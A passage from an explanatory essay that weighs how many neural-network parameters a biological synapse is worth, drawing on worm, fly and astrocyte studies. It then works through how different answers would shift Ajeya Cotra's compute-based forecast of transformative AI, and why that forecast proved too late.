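Benna and Fusi cite modelling work that needed at least three variables to match experiments on single synapses. They also point out that the variables that change more slowly could be elsewhere in the neuron or in other parts of the brain. For example, synapses in the hippocampus might hold the fast variables and synapses in the cortex the slow ones. A count of the brain's synapses would then already include the slow variables, so adding them as extra parameters would count them twice.

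The slow variables add little to the number of operations. Marblestone told Carlsmith that a complicated process adds much more computation if it has to run at every spike than if it changes the synapse gradually.

### Signals that reach many synapses at once

Neuromodulators such as dopamine can change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. The artificial unit in the first section had three weighted inputs that added up to 0.3. If a neuromodulator doubled all three weights, the sum would be 0.6. A single number, the scaling factor, would describe this change, even for a neuron with 10,000 synapses.

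Synapses respond differently to the same neuromodulator because they have different receptors. If neuron type determines the receptors, these differences add a few parameters per type. A neuromodulator would add a full parameter per synapse only if learning set each synapse's sensitivity separately.

The best evidence that synapses alone don't explain how signals travel comes from *C. elegans*, a worm whose wiring diagram is unusually complete. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded the others' responses. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. They compared the responses with a simulation built from the wiring diagram, which used synapse counts to set each connection's strength and gene expression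 to determine whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to have larger responses. But its predictions of the size of each response had an R² below zero, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When Randi and colleagues then optimized the strengths and signs of the existing connections, the fit improved but remained poor.

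One reason is that neurons can also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. These include neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Some of them acted in less than a second. In mutant worms that can't release them normally, fewer pairs of neurons responded to each other, and the wiring diagram predicted the responses somewhat better, though still not well.

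This is a serious problem for predicting a brain's activity from its synapses alone, but it is weaker evidence that each synapse needs more parameters. The missing signals mostly depend on which neurons release a chemical and which have receptors for it. The extra parameters would therefore be spread over the thousands of synapses that each neuron has in a human brain. However, Marblestone thought the interactions among the cortex's many neuropeptides might still require a lot of computing, even if each acts slowly.

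A small circuit that produces rhythms in crabs and other crustaceans suggests a more modest role for neuromodulators. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone pointed out that different neuromodulators can put this circuit into many states, but that standard models of neurons explain its fast activity fairly well within any one state. Marblestone suggested that the whole brain may work the same way.

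A model of the fruit fly brain has worked surprisingly well without neuromodulators. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They modeled every neuron as a point neuron with the same properties. The strength of each connection depended only on its number of synapses, and its sign on the neurotransmitter. By activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the team identified other neurons that laboratory tests then showed to be involved in feeding. They also used the model to trace a circuit that makes flies groom their antennae.

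The fly model had an easier test than the worm model because it only had to identify which neurons take part in a behaviour, not the size of the response in every pair of neurons. It can't predict how hunger changes a fly's response to sugar, or how the fly learns, because it leaves out the chemicals and synaptic changes involved. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so it also can't show how a signal quiets ongoing activity.

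### Could astrocytes store memories?

Some neuromodulators act partly through astrocytes, glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. One astrocyte can contact more than a million synapses. It detects their activity and can release chemicals that alter the synapses.

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) proposes that astrocytes also store memories. In the model, calcium flows between an astrocyte's branches, and the amount between each pair depends on an adjustable coefficient. This lets activity at one synapse affect a distant one. The coefficients store the memories, and the network can retrieve a whole memory from part of it. In a small demonstration, it stored and recalled 25 images.

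The paper's main claim is that its model stores more memories per unit as the network grows. With N neurons, the model has N² synapses and N² astrocyte branches, so the total number of units is on the order of N². It can store about N³ memories, or about N per unit. Earlier biological designs for this kind of memory stored a constant number per unit, regardless of network size.

The gain is much smaller when measured per parameter. Each memory contains N bits, so N³ memories contain N⁴ bits, and the model needs about N⁴ coefficients to store them. That is about one parameter per bit, as Kozachkov and colleagues say. The units seem to hold more only because the count leaves out the connections between branches.

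With 1,000 neurons, for example, the model has a million synapses, about as many as one astrocyte can reach. To store a billion memories, every branch would need an adjustable connection to every other, or a million per branch. Storing a million memories would take about 1,000 connections per branch, and storing 1,000 would take about one. An ordinary network can already store about 1,000 memories in its synapses, so the astrocyte would add nothing in that last case. If real astrocytes had thousands of adjustable connections per branch, which nobody has shown, one parameter per synapse would be a huge undercount.

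The experiments so far support a simpler role for glia. In *Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses* (2025), Katheryn Lefton and colleagues found that noradrenaline, a neuromodulator released when an animal is alert, weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus by acting on astrocytes, which then signal to the neurons. So astrocytes help the brain adjust many synapses together, but the result doesn't show that they store a separate memory for each one. Marblestone had made a similar point about zebrafish, in which glia gather evidence that influences behaviour, accepting that glia compute but seeing no evidence that including them would change estimates of how much the brain computes by orders of magnitude.

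Kozachkov and colleagues suggest testing their theory directly by blocking the flow of calcium inside astrocytes and seeing whether animals have trouble recalling memories.

### Parameters have companions too

Neural network parameters often have extra variables of their own during training, so a synapse with hidden variables is less different from a parameter than it looks. A common training technique called momentum adds a fraction of each parameter's previous change to its next one, so the computer has to store that change. Yu and colleagues trained their simulated synapses this way. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (which shows how changing the parameter would affect the error) and one of its square, making three stored numbers per parameter, including the parameter itself. Engineers don't count the averages in a model's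 size because the finished model doesn't need them, but a brain never stops learning, so it has to keep its equivalent variables.

Language models also have a short-term memory. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them when processing later tokens. GPT-3 stores two lists of 12,288 numbers in each of its 96 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers per token. At its limit of 2,048 tokens, it stores 4.8 billion numbers, about three for every 100 parameters. The Tsodyks–Markram model has two short-term variables per synapse if each synapse has its own, but far fewer than three per 100 synapses if all the synapses from one neuron share them.

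## Could a parameter do more than a synapse, and what does each answer imply for forecasts?

The roles of dendrites, plasticity and glia suggest that a synapse does more than a parameter. But Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, suspects that a synapse stores less knowledge than a parameter, because a chatbot has about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain yet holds far more general knowledge than any person.

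A forecast that assumes one parameter per synapse will predict human-level AI too late if one parameter can replace many synapses, and too early if replacing one synapse takes many parameters. The assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI are precise enough to calculate how many years the predicted date would shift.

### A trillion connections against a hundred trillion

In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows much more. To Hinton, this suggests that chatbots have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

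On the science programme StarTalk (2026), Hinton gave similar numbers but added that the brain and a language model face different learning problems. A person lives for only two or three billion seconds, so the brain has tens of thousands of synapses for every second of life. A language model has about 1 per cent as many connections and thousands of times more experience. The brain therefore has to learn as much as it can from each experience, while the model has to fit a vast amount of experience into few connections. Backpropagation is very good at the model's task, and Hinton sees this difference as one reason to doubt that the brain uses it.

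The qualification is also the main objection to the argument, since people may know fewer facts than a chatbot simply because they have come across fewer. Epoch AI, a research group, quotes Cotra's figure that people read three or four words a second. Someone reading at that pace for two billion seconds without sleeping would read about seven billion words. A trillion tokens, a modest amount of training text for a language model, is about a hundred times more.

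General knowledge also leaves out much of what a brain learns, such as how to recognise a face or catch a ball. So Hinton's comparison doesn't show that a synapse can hold less than a parameter, and measurements of bits per synapse and per parameter suggest that the two can hold similar amounts. The comparison does show that a trillion parameters can hold more written knowledge than any person has, which is evidence against the view that a model needs 100 trillion parameters to know as much as we do.

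### Is a parameter worth more than it used to be?

A parameter in a recent model may also do more than one in an older model. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this as "capability density" in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They used small reference models they had trained, in several sizes, and existing open models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with size. If a model with 2 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion would, its density is 3.

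Among 29 open models, the highest density, or capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, which was four months older and about three times the size. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, density grows almost elevenfold in a year, so a claim that one synapse is worth ten parameters would need to include a date.

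Some of this growth may come from more data rather than better use of each parameter. The calculation assumes the reference model trains on a trillion tokens, so a small model trained on more tokens gets a higher density even if its design is no better. Xiao and colleagues caution that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

Newer models show no sign of storing more plain facts per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested models on obscure questions, such as when a particular museum opened. A model can't work out such a date by reasoning. Even if it knows that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, it has to store about nine more bits to pick the right one. At a given size, newer models did no better on these questions than older ones. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a given size rose by about two percentage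 points a month.

The largest open model in that study had 1.6 trillion parameters, about a sixtieth of the number of synapses in a human brain. If the pattern holds, better training will let a model of that size reason better but won't let it store many more facts. That storage limit fits the earlier estimates of a few bits per parameter.

### Weak and duplicate synapses

Synapses might also do less than parameters because so many synapses are weak. In the rat hippocampus, for example, small spine heads, which go with weak synapses, are much more common than large ones. A weak synapse that usually releases no neurotransmitter has little effect on the next neuron.

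A weak synapse can still store information, because weakness is one of its possible states. Artificial networks also have many weights close to zero, and a parameter count includes all of them. Parameters that look dispensable can also be useful. Xiao and colleagues found that pruning, which removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least, usually lowers capability density, meaning that ability falls by more than the drop in parameters would suggest.

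Duplicate synapses are a better reason to count fewer parameters than synapses. An axon often makes several synapses on the same neuron, and a point neuron adds up their effects. The fruit fly model in the previous section treated all the synapses between two neurons as a single connection, so five synapses amounted to one weight. The paired synapses in the hippocampus, which shared an axon and a dendrite, were also nearly the same size, so the second of each pair stored almost nothing new.

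Duplicates on different branches, however, can increase what a neuron can learn. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. It should fire when two neighbours are active (AB, BC, CD or DA) but not when two opposite inputs are (AC or BD). No weighted sum can do this, because AB and CD together have the same total weight as AC and BD together. A neuron with four branches can do it if each branch receives one pair of neighbours and responds only when both are active. Each input then needs two synapses, on different branches.

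Real dendrites may make some use of duplicate synapses from the same axon. The smallest network that imitated a layer 5 cell connected many of its inputs more than once, and hippocampal synapses from one axon onto different dendrites were no more similar in size than randomly chosen synapses. The discount for duplicates should depend on how many of them share a branch.

### From spikes to training compute

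Forecasts based on the brain usually start from how many operations it performs, not how much it stores. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's operations per second by multiplying the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by the operations needed for each spike. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second).

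This range already leaves room for synapses that are more complicated than weights, including those with short-term plasticity.

Cotra used this work to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, or AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central estimate was that such a model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is higher than the 10¹⁵ in the middle of Carlsmith's range because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones.

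As Epoch AI explains, Cotra then assumed that the model's ratio of parameters to operations would be similar to that of existing networks, rather than giving it one parameter per synapse. GPT-3, for example, uses about two operations per parameter for each token. A person reads about five tokens a second, so GPT-3 would need about ten operations per parameter per second to keep pace. At that ratio, a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have 10¹⁵ parameters, or ten for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses.

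Training compute depends on how much data the model needs. Cotra assumed the amount of data grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. She multiplied this amount by the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. If the horizon is a few seconds or minutes, the central estimate is about 10³² operations. If it is weeks or years, the estimate is about 10³⁷.

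### What ten times as many parameters would do

Suppose a synapse is equivalent to ten times as many parameters as Cotra's method implies. The model then needs about 6.3 (10^0.8) times as much data. If it also performs ten times as many operations on each piece of data, as it would if operations grew in proportion to parameters, training takes about 63 times as much compute. If the extra parameters add no operations, as with parts of a network that are used only occasionally, training takes about 6.3 times as much compute.

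To turn this into years, we need the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computing available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles 13 times a decade, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

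Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, gives two faster growth rates, the 3.6 times a year that Cotra expected and the 10.7 times a year that happened.

| What the model needs, compared with Cotra's estimate | Training compute | Shift at 2.5× a year | Shift at 3.6× a year | Shift at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the parameters, same operations | 6.3 times | 2.0 years later | 1.4 years later | 0.8 years later |
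| 10 times the parameters and operations | 63 times | 4.6 years later | 3.2 years later | 1.7 years later |
| 1,000 times the parameters and operations | 250,000 times | 14 years later | 10 years later | 5 years later |
| A hundredth of the parameters and operations | 1/4,000 | 9 years earlier | 6.5 years earlier | 3.5 years earlier |

Cotra's median was around 2050, so on her own assumptions a tenfold increase in parameters would move it to the mid-2050s. The delay would be longer if spending had by then reached her cap of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. The exponent of 0.8 matters little. If data had to grow in direct proportion to parameters, the 63-fold increase in training compute would become 100-fold, which would add about half a year at the slowest rate.

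The overall forecast would shift by less than the table suggests, because only 65 per cent of its weight was on estimates that derive the parameter count in this way. Another 10 per cent, for example, was on the computation done by all animals with neurons over the course of evolution, which does not depend on how many parameters a synapse is worth. Cotra thought horizon length was the biggest uncertainty. Moving from the shortest range of horizons to the longest multiplies training compute by 100,000, nearly as much as a thousandfold increase in parameters and operations would.

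### The cost of imitating every neuron

After the study that imitated a single cortical neuron came out in 2021, a participant in an online discussion estimated what it meant for Cotra's forecast. They assumed that the imitating network had 100,000 parameters and ran once every millisecond, which takes 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's central estimate, but they mistakenly gave it as 10¹⁷, only ten times her estimate.

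The real network was also about a hundred times larger than assumed. With 10.1 million weights and two operations per weight, each neuron needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and the whole brain needs 2 × 10²¹, which is 200,000 times Cotra's estimate. If parameters rose in proportion, the forecast date would be about 24 years later at the growth rate she assumed for the years after 2025.

Much of that delay disappears if we use the smallest network that passed the same test. It has 5,329 parameters, which lowers the total to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is still too high, because it treats the cerebellum's tiny granule cells like large cortical neurons. Counting only the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex gives 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range and, by coincidence, to the number in the original post.

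The same participant doubted that the study was very relevant to Cotra's forecast, because her method estimates how large a network must be to match the brain's abilities, not to simulate its neurons. On that view, 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a rough ceiling for the neocortex, and the compute needed could be far lower.

### Why the forecast was too late

By 2026, Cotra's median forecast of around 2050 looked much too late, but assumptions about parameters per synapse explained little of the error. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of it to algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent, a threefold improvement.

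Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't measure their progress towards it directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

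Growth of 10.7 times a year rather than 3.6 makes a difference of almost 700-fold over six years. That is about the same as the effect of a 38-fold error in both the parameters and the operations a model needs. John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, without changing its assumptions about the brain, and got a forecast of human-level AI in 2030.

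The threefold figure is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, counting improvements made after the initial training on text.

Figures from Anthropic also suggest that better algorithms account for much of the progress in AI capabilities. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The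 difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

Cotra's estimates are in operations at 2020 levels of algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. That is more than Cotra's estimate of 10²⁸, which is based on the computation a brain does while growing up. Cotra's estimate for a brain-sized network with a short horizon, 10³², is about 1,400 times larger. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would close that gap in about three years, or in just under five if the network needed ten times as many parameters and operations.
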